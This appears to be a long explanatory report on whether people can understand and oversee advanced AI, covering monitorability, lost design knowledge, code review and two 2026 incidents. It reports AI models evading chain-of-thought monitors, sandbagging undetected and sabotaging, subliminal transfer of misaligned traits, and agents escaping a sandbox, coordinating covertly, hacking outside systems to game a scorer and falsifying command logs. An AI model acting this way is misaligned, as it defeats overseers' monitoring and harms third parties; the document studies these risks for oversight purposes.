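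Chain-of-thought monitoring is fragile because it can fail if any one of several conditions is not met. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) sets out five. One is that the model must need to write out its reasoning to do complex tasks. A model that can do them without this may leave nothing useful to read.

Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than those of earlier models. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol does, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's internal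 monitors.

These results come largely from tests in which people told the model to evade its monitors, so they show what it can do more than what it tends to do. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and concluded that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need less reasoning. The ability to evade monitors still matters, because monitors are partly meant to catch the rare case in which a model tries to hide something.

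Wang and colleagues discuss two proposed explanations for the decline. The first is that more capable models may not need to write as much. Other researchers have found that Astra can solve complex reasoning problems without any chain of thought. The second is that Astra may have a looped architecture, which passes activations through the same layers several times for each word, so the model can do more computation without writing anything down. One small looped model normally runs its 48 layers four times, which gives it the same effective depth as a model with 192 layers.

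To test the second explanation, Wang and colleagues gave small looped models questions along with a hint, and asked whether a monitor could tell that the models had relied on it. Let p₁ be the success rate with the hint and p₀ the rate without it. At least a share

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of the successes must then be due to the hint. The monitorability score is the share of successes in which the monitor detects reliance on the hint, divided by R, with a maximum of 100%. If a hint raises success from 40% to 80%, for example, R is one half, and a monitor that detects reliance in 30% of the successes gives a score of 60%.

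The researchers then told the models to conceal the hint and increased the number of loops from four to eight. On logic questions, the smallest model's score fell from 77.9% to 41.8%. Scores also fell on science and engineering questions but changed little on the other five kinds of task. When Wang and colleagues compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth, they found no evidence that looped models were harder to monitor in general. Results from models this small are weak evidence about Astra, but the experiment suggests that looping alone does not explain the decline.

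Several safety experts told Fortune that they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying its looped design and extending it until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. But the decline may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports a training method that substantially restored monitorability in models whose chains of thought had become less informative. The method also made the behaviour of ordinary models easier to predict, both from their chains of thought and from their activations. It is not yet known whether the method would work on a model as capable as Astra, or hold up when the model is trying to hide something.

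### Are some systems impossible to understand?

Better methods might remove these limits, but some results suggest that part of the problem is permanent. The best known is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It shows that if some programs have a property concerning what they do and others lack it, no general procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

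To see why, suppose a checker could determine whether any program would ever open the sluice at a waterworks. We could take a program P that has nothing to do with sluices and write a new program that runs P and then opens the sluice. The new program opens the sluice if and only if P finishes, so the checker could also determine whether P finishes. But Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program, so the checker can't exist.

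The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but people can still verify particular ones. For example, a program with only the instruction "keep the sluice shut" will never open it. Engineers can also prove properties of much longer programs if they write them with a proof in mind. An overseer needs a verdict only on the system she is reviewing, and she can reject any system whose makers can't supply a proof.

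Rice's theorem also does not apply directly to one pass through a neural network. The pass has a fixed number of steps, so it always finishes, and a limit on input length makes the number of possible inputs finite. There are still too many to check in practice, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 texts of just 100 tokens. An agent that can run indefinitely and store as much as it likes is closer to the programs the theorem covers. But the theorem would limit a superintelligence as much as it limits us, so it does not show that people in particular will be unable to understand one.

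Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that some decisions of advanced AI will be unexplainable, meaning that no explanation of them can be both completely accurate and comprehensible. He also argues that some accurate explanations will be incomprehensible, because no human could completely understand them. In his example, a neural network uses 100 facts about an applicant to decide whether to approve a loan. An explanation that mentions only the two most important facts is inaccurate because the other 98 also contributed, and one that includes every fact and weight is just a copy of the network.

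He supports the first claim with a result about data compression. There are 2^N strings of N binary digits but only 2^N − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. If an explanation is a shorter description of a decision and the model that produced it, some decisions have no explanation.

This shows that some cases are incompressible, but not that they include the decisions people care about. It also sets too high a standard. Yampolskiy himself says that an explanation must keep the information relevant to the decision, which allows it to leave out the rest. Physicists can explain why a tyre's pressure rises on a hot day without tracking individual molecules. Similarly, if a higher income alone would have got the applicant the loan, that fact explains the refusal well enough for many purposes.

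A second argument compares decisions to mathematical statements and explanations to proofs. Since Gödel showed that some true statements have no proof, Yampolskiy concludes that some decisions have no explanation. But explaining why a system made a decision is different from proving that the decision was right. Researchers may be able to trace through a chess program's computation why it sacrificed its queen, even if nobody can prove that the sacrifice was the best move.

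Yampolskiy's argument from human limits is more convincing. People can hold only about seven items in short-term memory, and an explanation with a million interdependent steps might be too long for anyone to follow. A system could offer a simpler version, but a person who couldn't follow the full one might not be able to tell an honest simplification from a persuasive lie. How often this will happen depends on future systems and people, and no theorem establishes it.

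The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, considers how far behind people might fall. At a meeting in October 2026, he joined a group that tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would be acceptable. The suggestions ranged from better cybersecurity to a guarantee that AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the participants disagreed because they were imagining different outcomes. If self-improvement doesn't simply fizzle out, he distinguishes three levels:

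1. AI becomes a much stronger version of what exists today. It breaks into computers and proves theorems far more easily, but still acts mostly in the digital world.
2. AI also acts directly in the physical world, for example by running factories that build robots, but people can still understand its reasoning.
3. AI conceives of the world in a fundamentally different way. People see the world changing but lack the concepts to understand what is happening.

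Conitzer compares the third level to asking a dog whether its owner should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can show whether it would rather have dinner or go to the park, but it can't give useful advice about emigrating, and even after the move it will not understand what the alternative was. He complains that hardly anyone seems to have worked out which level to expect, or what it depends on, but he does not say that the third is likely.

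A dog has some of the four kinds of understanding. It can predict a walk when its owner picks up the lead, and change its owner's behaviour by whining at the door. People at the third level might likewise predict and influence some of an AI's behaviour without being able to explain it. But a dog's experience of walks would not prepare it for an airport, and people's predictions would probably fail in the same way when the AI did something new.

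Some people reply that human intelligence is universal, so we can eventually understand anything, even if slowly. Unlike dogs, people can write things down, invent notation and build instruments, and they can teach in a few years what took centuries to discover. Schoolchildren now learn algebra that once occupied the best mathematicians. People might also learn from AI. Barez and colleagues suggest that, as well as checking a model trained on chess or Go, researchers could study it to recover solutions that its developers had not anticipated.

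Conitzer doubts that understanding can be extended without limit. Quantum physics may already be near the edge of what people can grasp intuitively, even though they can calculate the results of experiments. He imagines aliens with poor intuition for ordinary mechanics who could predict the result of any experiment with moving bodies, yet never think of the wheel. People with tools that give correct predictions might therefore still be unable to see what is possible.

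Neither side can settle this in advance, but the history of science supports the reply, at least for concepts that people can learn in steps. It offers less reassurance that people can learn them quickly enough. If researchers need a year to explain a model and its developer replaces it every three months, they will finish each explanation after the model has gone out of use, even if nothing about it is beyond human understanding.

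## How builders lose knowledge of what they built

Even developers who can't explain what happens inside a model usually know why they chose its data and rewards. They can later lose this design knowledge, and if AI does enough of the building, they may never have it.

### What documents leave out

Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that writing everything down is not enough to preserve programmers' knowledge of what they built. In his view, programmers mainly produce a "theory" in their own heads, and the program and its documents are secondary. He took the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom a person who has a theory of an activity can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

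Programmers who have the theory of a program can say which part of the world each piece deals with and why it is the way it is. They can also see how a new demand resembles something the program already does. Suppose a payroll program rounds overtime to the nearest quarter of an hour. The programmer who wrote that rule remembers that it came from a union agreement, so when the union negotiates a rule for night shifts, she knows where in the code the new rule belongs. A newcomer might add a separate calculation that gives the right answer this year but fails when the agreement changes.

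Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can carry out. One group had written a good one, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language. The second group had the full annotated program, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice from the first group. It still proposed several major additions that ignored facilities the compiler already had, which the documents discussed at length. The first group spotted these mistakes instantly and suggested simpler solutions. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without this advice. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but so many additions had been made that it was no longer effective.

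Naur drew on cases he had seen himself or heard about from people involved, so they can't show how often this happens. He also argued that documents must always fall short. He compared recognising that a new demand resembles an old one to recognising a face, and thought that nobody could reduce either to written rules. But documents can contain examples as well as rules. Working through textbook problems helps physics students learn to see that a pendulum and a planet obey the same laws, so good documents may pass on more of a theory than Naur allowed.

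He called a program dead once the team that had its theory broke up, even if computers still ran it, and he held that nobody could rebuild the theory from documents alone. A case from outside computing suggests that a later team can sometimes recover lost design knowledge if it can also experiment.

### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in some American nuclear warheads. A plant in Tennessee made it in the 1980s, and the government later dismantled the production line. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, needed more of it to refurbish a submarine-launched warhead called the W76. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by US congressional auditors, says that by then NNSA no longer knew how to make Fogbank, because it had kept few records of the process and almost all the staff who understood production had retired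 or left.

NNSA recognised the risk and planned to build a new plant early enough to allow two years of practice, test the process meanwhile in a surviving pilot plant, and develop an alternative material. However, the new plant opened about a year late, and the pilot plant lost its funding for a time. NNSA also dropped the alternative material because it was confident it could repeat what it had done before, an assumption it had warned against in its own review of an earlier warhead programme. In March 2007 staff found problems in the final batches of Fogbank, and the first refurbished W76 was ready a year late, in September 2008.

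GAO puts the extra cost at $69 million. NNSA spent $22 million of this on solving the production problems and $23 million on the alternative material, which it took up again in 2007. It spent the remaining $24 million on keeping a warhead assembly plant on stand-by.

TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* describes what went wrong when staff tried to remake Fogbank, citing a 2009 article from Los Alamos National Laboratory. They reconstructed the process from historical records, and the new plant made a purer material than the old one. But the warhead needed one of the impurities that the new process removed. The original makers had apparently depended on this impurity without documenting it. If so, they knew how to make Fogbank without fully knowing why their method worked, and the later team ended up with a better explanation than they had.

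NNSA rejected GAO's account. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reproduces the agency's answers, in which it denied forgetting the recipe and said that any new production line for such a complex material runs into difficulties. But NNSA conceded that the departure of experienced staff had made the task harder. The Center argued separately that GAO's findings were evidence of bad management, not of a shortage of expertise. GAO's report gives this some support, since the plant's opening and the warhead were delayed by almost exactly the same length of time. Most plausibly, lost knowledge made the project risky, and poor management then used up the time NNSA had set aside for relearning.

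Relearning was possible because some records and a pilot plant remained, and because staff could test whether each batch met the requirements. The material also stayed the same during the eight years of relearning. An AI company that keeps its code, data and old models can also run experiments, and far more cheaply than a weapons plant. But it may replace its leading model several times a year, so the system its staff are trying to understand keeps changing.

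### Approving work that nobody has followed

In AI development, the loss often begins with delegation. A manager who gives a job to an engineer may not understand the result, but the engineer does, and the manager can ask her. When the engineer passes the job to an AI agent, there may be no person who understands the result.

The laboratories' published figures don't measure whether people understand the work their AI systems do. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that on Epoch AI's scale, which Anthropic uses, Claude can "lead" a task even if the person who approves the work doesn't understand it. OpenAI counts how often people intervene in its agents' tasks, but this doesn't measure understanding either. An engineer may intervene because she has found a flaw in the agent's reasoning, or only because a test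 failed and she wants the agent to try again.

Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, published a scale of AI adoption in July 2026 and placed Anthropic on step 3, "pushing toward 4". According to Bodkin and colleagues, people at step 3 manage by exception, reviewing only flagged cases, and nothing requires documentation that a person could follow. At step 4, Claude starts most of the agents itself.

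Some laboratory staff say they have already lost track of the work they do with AI models. Bodkin and colleagues quote a personal statement on AI risk by OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that human researchers are losing "the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research that models drive. He added that he barely looks at raw code any more. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said that staff now have no real choice but to ask a second copy of Astra to read what the first has produced. He thought people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. An Anthropic employee, quoted in a company report, described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

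This testimony is good evidence about the speakers' own habits, because they know those habits better than anyone and have little reason to make them look worse. It is weaker evidence about their colleagues' habits. Selsam was writing about the risks of AI, and Bodkin and colleagues chose the quotations to support a proposal that auditors question developers about their work. Engineers who still read every line also have less reason to post about it.

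### More code than people can read

Even an engineer who wants to follow all the new code may not have the time. If reading one engineer's daily code used to take a colleague an hour, it would take a full working day after the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it, and a company in that position has to either accept the delay or read less of the code.

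Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of this in public code. They studied 2,135 open-source projects from 224 organisations that develop AI, comparing the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were in use, with the nine months to June 2026. In these projects, a contributor proposes a change, others can review it and comment on particular lines, and someone then merges it into the shared code. The researchers identified AI involvement mainly by traces that coding tools leave, such as a note naming Claude as co-author. By the last quarter, 17% of proposed changes carried such a trace.

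Among 337 regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted in a quarter rose from about 6,300 lines to about 17,700. The next table shows what happened to human review. "Ordinary" changes are those with no trace of AI, and both categories exclude 42 accounts that merged very large numbers of changes. The last two rows are calculated from the totals that Bodkin and colleagues published.

| | Ordinary changes, early 2024 | Ordinary changes, June 2026 | Changes with a trace of AI, June 2026 |
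|---|---|---|---|
| Share of merged changes that a person reviewed | About 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Lines in the average reviewed change | About 370 | About 600 | About 770 |
| Comments on the average reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

People were as likely to review an ordinary change in 2026 as in 2024, but they left less than half as many comments per line. Most of this fall came from changes getting larger. Reviewers wrote about a quarter fewer comments on each ordinary change, while the average change grew by about two-thirds. A reviewed change with a trace of AI received as many comments as an ordinary one, but it contained more code.

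The lower review rate for AI changes is less worrying than it looks, because it seems to come from a limited number of very busy projects. The gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted each project by its number of main contributors instead of its number of changes. For the 42 high-volume accounts, the share of changes that a person reviewed fell from about 49% to 20%. But the share was still 44% in June 2026 among projects that were active throughout the study, so projects that joined or became active later probably explain much of the fall.

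The fall in comments per line is more robust, since it also appears when the comparison includes only projects active throughout, but it doesn't show that reviewers understand less. A reviewer who understands a change may have nothing to say about it, and an automated reviewer may already have raised the routine points. The line counts also include generated files that nobody would normally read. The review rate, by contrast, can overstate how much people scrutinize changes, because it counts a person who clicks "approve" without reading the change.

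The study also can't show how much of the trend AI caused. Contributors with no detected AI use more than doubled their output too, perhaps because many of them used tools that leave no trace. Findings from public projects may not apply to the laboratories, which use more AI and don't publish comparable data on how their staff review code. Bodkin and colleagues accept that these measures, whether they change or stay stable, can't prove whether understanding has declined or is sound. They recommend using the measures to decide where to look more closely.

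### When the people who know leave

Staff turnover threatens whatever knowledge people still have. Suppose each engineer has a 20% chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others. If only one engineer understands a component, there is a 49% chance that nobody who understands it will remain after three years. If two understand it, the chance is 24%, and if four do, it is 6%. Delegation and volume make turnover more dangerous because they reduce the number of people who understood each component to begin with. Departures are often not independent, however, since a rival may hire most of a team at once.

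AI agents create their own kind of turnover. An agent that wrote a component last month doesn't carry its reasons into a new conversation unless the software around it saved them, and the company may have replaced the model by then. An engineer who asks the current model why the component works as it does is, in effect, asking a newcomer who has read the code. Naur thought that programmers could acquire a program's theory only by working closely with people who already had it. If the engineers who commissioned the component never understood it, a new recruit has nobody at the company to learn from.

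### Skills that fade without practice

A company may keep its staff but find that they can't do the work it needs. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how this happens in places such as chemical plants. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave a human operator to watch the machinery and take over when it fails. But failures are often the hardest situations to handle, and the operator has had little recent practice because the machinery does the ordinary work. People also find it hard to stay alert when almost nothing happens. The most reliable systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

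Bainbridge also noticed that the first operators of an automated plant had often run it by hand, and that their successors would lack this experience. AI companies may now be at a similar point. Their senior engineers learned by writing and debugging their own code, but recruits who direct agents from their first day may do little of either.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how AI affects this kind of learning. They asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them, and gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the other group, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The group with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due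 to chance.

Shen and Tamkin assigned the assistant at random, so its availability probably caused the gap. But they measured what people learned about one library in a single session, with a quiz straight afterwards. The result is weak evidence about whether experienced engineers forget what they already know, or whether beginners catch up after months of work. It supports Bainbridge's concern about successors more than her concern about skills that fade. Bodkin and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Kosmyna and others, in which people who relied on a language model to write essays remembered less and felt less ownership of the result. This adds only a little evidence, because writing an essay is rather different from maintaining a large program.

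The most important skill for AI companies may be finding faults, since people have to do this when an automated process goes wrong. An engineer who has never traced an error through training code by hand may not know where to begin when the agents that normally do it give contradictory answers.

### Could AI give the knowledge back?

AI may also be the best remedy yet for this problem. People often document their work badly because documentation takes time and brings little credit. A coding agent can describe every change as it makes it, and a company can keep the log of what the agent tried and rejected, a record that human programmers rarely leave. Newcomers can then ask a model as many questions as they like without taking up a colleague's time.

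Naur's argument against documents doesn't rule this out. He contrasted a programmer's theory with written rules, which he said can't capture similarities such as those between faces or tunes. But neural networks now recognise faces and tunes without anyone writing down the rules. If having a theory means being able to do something, explain it and answer questions about it, a model that could do all this for a program would pass Ryle's test, whatever one thinks about machine understanding. It could advise each new team as the original authors advised the second group in the compiler case.

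Some evidence suggests that AI can help people learn. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, participants who had the assistant write or repair most of the code averaged less than 40% on the quiz. Those who used it to explain the code or answer conceptual questions averaged at least 65%, roughly the same as people without AI. These groups were small, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who scored better may have been more curious to begin with. Saunders and colleagues reported in 2022 that critiques written by a model helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed in summaries. Neither experiment compared AI with a system's own makers, so the claim that AI can teach people about a system better than its makers did remains untested.

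An explanation also has to be true, and the people who most need it are poorly equipped to judge whether it is. In Naur's example, the second group had read the documents and believed its proposals were sound. If the first group had given it confident but mistaken advice, it would probably have accepted that too. Engineers can check some explanations by experiment. If a model's explanation is that a filter in the training code exists to remove duplicate documents, they can feed it duplicates and see what happens. Experiments are less useful for checking the reasons behind a choice, because a filter that removes duplicates may have had another purpose as well.

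Being able to get knowledge from an AI is not quite the same as having it. The difference hardly matters day to day, but it becomes very important if engineers have to investigate the AI itself or have switched it off because they no longer trust it. In Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors*, Thomas Cao, who teaches technology policy at Tufts University, suggests measuring human oversight by how long engineers take to notice a problem and recognise how serious it is. A company could use that measure to compare engineers who learned a system from AI with those who built it themselves. If both groups did equally well with the AI switched off, that would be much better evidence for AI as a teacher than anything published so far.

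## What oversight can do without understanding

People who can't explain an AI system may still be able to oversee it. Oversight consists of four tasks: noticing what the system does, judging whether that is acceptable, correcting the system, and stopping it. These tasks need different kinds of understanding, so a person who can't do one may still manage another.

### The four tasks

Suppose an AI system assigns patients to beds across a group of hospitals, and nobody can explain how it chooses. A manager can still notice that it has started sending elderly patients to distant hospitals by comparing its assignments with last month's. To do this, she needs some idea of what is normal, which is a modest form of prediction. She also needs good records, and she will miss anything they don't cover.

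Judging the change is harder for her. Elderly patients may recover better at the distant hospitals, or those hospitals may simply report deaths late, which makes them look safer to the system. She can find out which is true if the results appear soon and someone can measure them. If they take years, or if she wants to know what the system would do in an epidemic, she needs an explanation of its choices or well-tested predictions.

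Correcting the system requires control over it. Without an explanation of its behavior, an overseer can still go back to last month's version, forbid long patient transfers, or ask the developer to retrain and retest the system. These remedies are blunt. A ban on long transfers would also block some that patients need, and the system might produce the same result in another way.

Stopping the system usually takes the least understanding. The manager has to know where it is running and have the means to switch it off. But if the hospitals have no other way to assign beds, switching it off could cost lives. Suppose that stopping costs C and prevents a harm H if the alarm is genuine, which has probability p. Stopping is worthwhile if

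pH > C, that is, p > C/H.

If stopping the system would prevent 100 times as much harm as it would cause, a 1% chance that the alarm is genuine is enough to justify stopping it. If the hospitals then close their admissions offices and stopping becomes fifty times as harmful, the manager has to be at least 50% sure. The more people depend on a system, the surer they have to be that something is wrong before they can reasonably stop it, and this is often hard to judge without an explanation. The harm from stopping a system would also deter workers from shutting it down by refusing to work.

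### Medicines, institutions and animals

People safely use many things they can't explain. Doctors recommended aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain, and scientists still disagree about exactly how general anaesthetics make people unconscious. Most citizens couldn't describe how a central bank works, and riders control horses without knowing any neuroscience. It may therefore seem unreasonable to insist that people understand AI systems before relying on them.

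These examples show that safe use doesn't always require an explanation. With medicines, though, other protections take its place. Researchers have tried the drug on many people, and the tablets on sale contain the same molecule as those in the trials. A patient who knows nothing about the drug can rely on chemists and regulators who know a good deal about it. A bad reaction usually harms one patient at a time, and doctors can stop the treatment. Without these protections, the results can be terrible. Thalidomide went on sale in 1957 without adequate tests of its effects in pregnancy, and it had harmed about 10,000 babies by the time most manufacturers withdrew it in 1961 and 1962.

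Trials are less informative when a system modifies itself, because the system being tested keeps changing. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses, a tester needs to see about 300,000 uses without a failure, which takes a month at 10,000 uses a day. If the system changes itself every week, no version lasts long enough to complete the test, so the tester has to assume that results from earlier versions still apply. That assumption may be reasonable after a small change to one tool, but it is risky after a change to the weights.

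Cleverer testers would not fully solve this problem, because some effects take time to appear. Conitzer quotes Anthropic's remark that more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use".

Self-modification also makes it harder to rely on experts elsewhere, because they may have studied a version that is no longer in use. If AI designed the changes, there may be no human expert on the current version. Whether the damage from a failure stays limited depends more on how people use the system than on self-modification. A million copies of one model share its faults, so they could all fail on the same day, whether or not the model modifies itself.

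Institutions and animals are better comparisons in one way, because they change. A parliament can even amend its own rules for making rules. But a parliament is made up of people, whose motives other people understand from long experience, and its decisions have little effect unless many others cooperate. Horses differ from one another, but people have bred and ridden them for thousands of years, and the species changes slowly.

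Influenza changes much faster, and people still manage it fairly well. Laboratories around the world track the virus and manufacturers regularly update the vaccine, although nobody can predict exactly how the virus will evolve. So people can manage something they don't fully understand if they can retest it as fast as it changes. A developer could meet this condition by limiting how often a system may modify itself. The comparison with medicines works well for a fixed model with a narrow job, but less well for a system that changes faster than anyone can test it.

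### Why the finished product may not be enough

Even a thorough test of each version might miss something that depends on how the version came about. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, gave the classic example in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. It concerns a compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions. In outline, the trick works as follows:

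1. Someone alters the compiler so that whenever it translates the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password that opens every account.
2. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would see this alteration. So the culprit also makes the compiler recognise its own source code and add both alterations whenever it translates that.
3. The culprit runs the altered source code through the compiler once, installs the result, and deletes the alterations from the source code.

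From then on, anyone who feeds the clean source code to the compiler gets another corrupted compiler. An inspector could read every line of source code for both programs and find nothing wrong. The flaw is only in the machine instructions, which are far harder to read.

The remedy is to rebuild the suspect compiler using an independent one, as David A. Wheeler's *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005) describes. The inspector compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a different compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the new one should match it exactly. The inspector doesn't have to understand how either compiler works, and an attacker could defeat the check only by corrupting both in compatible ways.

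This would be much harder to do for a leading AI model. A second training run would be very expensive, and two runs on the same data rarely produce identical weights, so inspectors could compare only the models' behavior. They might also struggle to find an independent source, because developers now train models on text written by other models.

Thompson's example requires someone to act deliberately, but an AI model can pass on a trait without anyone intending it. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers, then trained a "student" model on the rest. After this training, the student named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%.

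The researchers also used a teacher model that they had trained to behave badly. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from the lists it produced, but a student trained on those lists still gave harmful answers to some ordinary questions. Someone who read the training data would have seen only harmless-looking lists of numbers.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when the teacher and the student shared the same base model. They also proved a result that helps explain why. If two networks start from the same weights, a small training step that makes the student imitate the teacher on any material also tends to move it towards the teacher in other respects.

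Later work has strengthened the finding but narrowed its scope. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version in April 2026, and Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) confirms that unwanted traits can persist even after developers scrub the data. It also reports that the researchers don't know how the data carry the traits and tested only simple ones, such as a favourite animal or tree. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi et al., 2025) found that small changes, such as rewording the prompts, usually suppressed the effect.

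Subliminal learning therefore does not happen between just any two AI models. But self-improvement is one of the settings where its main condition, that teacher and student share a base model, is easiest to meet. In SEAL, for example, a model writes training material for a copy of itself.

Testing the student can still reveal the trait. Cloud and colleagues found the preference for owls by asking about favourite animals, but they already knew which trait to look for. An inspector who had only the finished student would have to guess. If she also had a record of which model wrote the data, she could test the student for that model's known faults. Knowing how a model was made can make up for some of what we can't explain about it, and it is much easier to record a model's ancestry than to explain its behaviour.

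### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws when some of the agents escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to 11–13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about its own systems on 19 July, and staff did not find evidence linking their agents to the attack until the next day.

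OpenAI staff noticed warning signs before the Hugging Face breach but misjudged them. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. The staff on call traced that alert to agents using the message board but decided the test could continue. They could have judged the behaviour better without understanding the models' inner workings, because agents that were secretly communicating had already broken the conditions of the test.

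Stopping the agents didn't require a full explanation either. OpenAI began disabling the test on 20 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. It published its technical explanation on 26 August. But staff did need to know where the models were running. They had reported the whole family of models shut down by 23 July, but then found one more version and shut it down on 29 July.

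Outside investigators could learn a surprising amount about the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The investigators learned much of this from the agents' chains of thought, where the agents often wrote openly about cheating.

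The records were not entirely reliable. In about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, agents had falsified some of the commands they appeared to run. All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests, apparently aimed at deceiving the scorer rather than people. But the investigators could not rule out a more skilful falsification, which would have been harder to find.

They also could not say how training had produced this behaviour, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI set the terms, which also excluded the agents' separate attack on the company's own systems. According to The Decoder, METR proposes more broadly that investigations of serious incidents should cover the motives behind the misbehaviour and how those motives arose. Axios reports OpenAI's explanation that models sometimes received rewards during one training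 run after they had exploited flaws in their environment. This helps to explain why the agents tried such methods, but it doesn't identify what happened inside them.

OpenAI could close the routes that the agents had used without knowing why the agents looked for them. To remove the tendency to look for such routes, developers need either to know what causes it or to keep changing the training and testing the results.

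The other incident took much longer to come to light. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on documents from the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past runs. The company emailed a public inbox at the responsible agency on 10 September, and the agency took the portal offline five days later.

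OpenAI recorded the breach about 54 days after it happened, and took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. The agency could close the portal as soon as it knew about the flaw, whatever the agent's reasons had been, so waiting for a better explanation delayed a step that didn't depend on one.

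OpenAI later got better at noticing such behaviour. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said the company now monitors models in real time during training tests, and an alarm goes off if they use the internet in a forbidden way. This allowed OpenAI to warn the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. It did this by watching the agents' connections, without having to explain the models.

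Neither incident involved a system that redesigned itself to become more capable. Some of the July agents tampered with the software that ran their commands, but they did this to falsify records. Afterwards, OpenAI still had the model mainly responsible and could preserve it for study. If a system had rewritten itself during the attack, the version investigators wanted to examine might no longer have existed, unless developers had stored a copy out of the system's reach.

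### AI overseeing AI

The METR team could not have read all its evidence, because most of the transcripts were extremely long, often millions of tokens. The investigators had AI agents search the transcripts and summarise what they found. Information Age reports that OpenAI is using its models for a larger review of the same kind, searching about 50 petabytes of data for other incidents at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. If only a thousandth of that data were text, one person working full time would need about 300,000 years to read it.

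This is the simplest argument for letting AI oversee AI. In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2026) makes the related argument that there isn't enough human attention to monitor all the agents that companies want to put to work on AI research. People would have to rely on AI for reports about what other AI was doing.

Human overseers may lack skill as well as time. Yang and colleagues point out that human feedback may become less informative as models approach or exceed human ability. A teacher who can't tell a good proof from an excellent one will give both the same mark, so the pupil doesn't learn which is better. An AI evaluator might be able to tell them apart, and it doesn't get bored. Checking an answer is also often easier than producing it, so a weaker system can sometimes check a stronger one.

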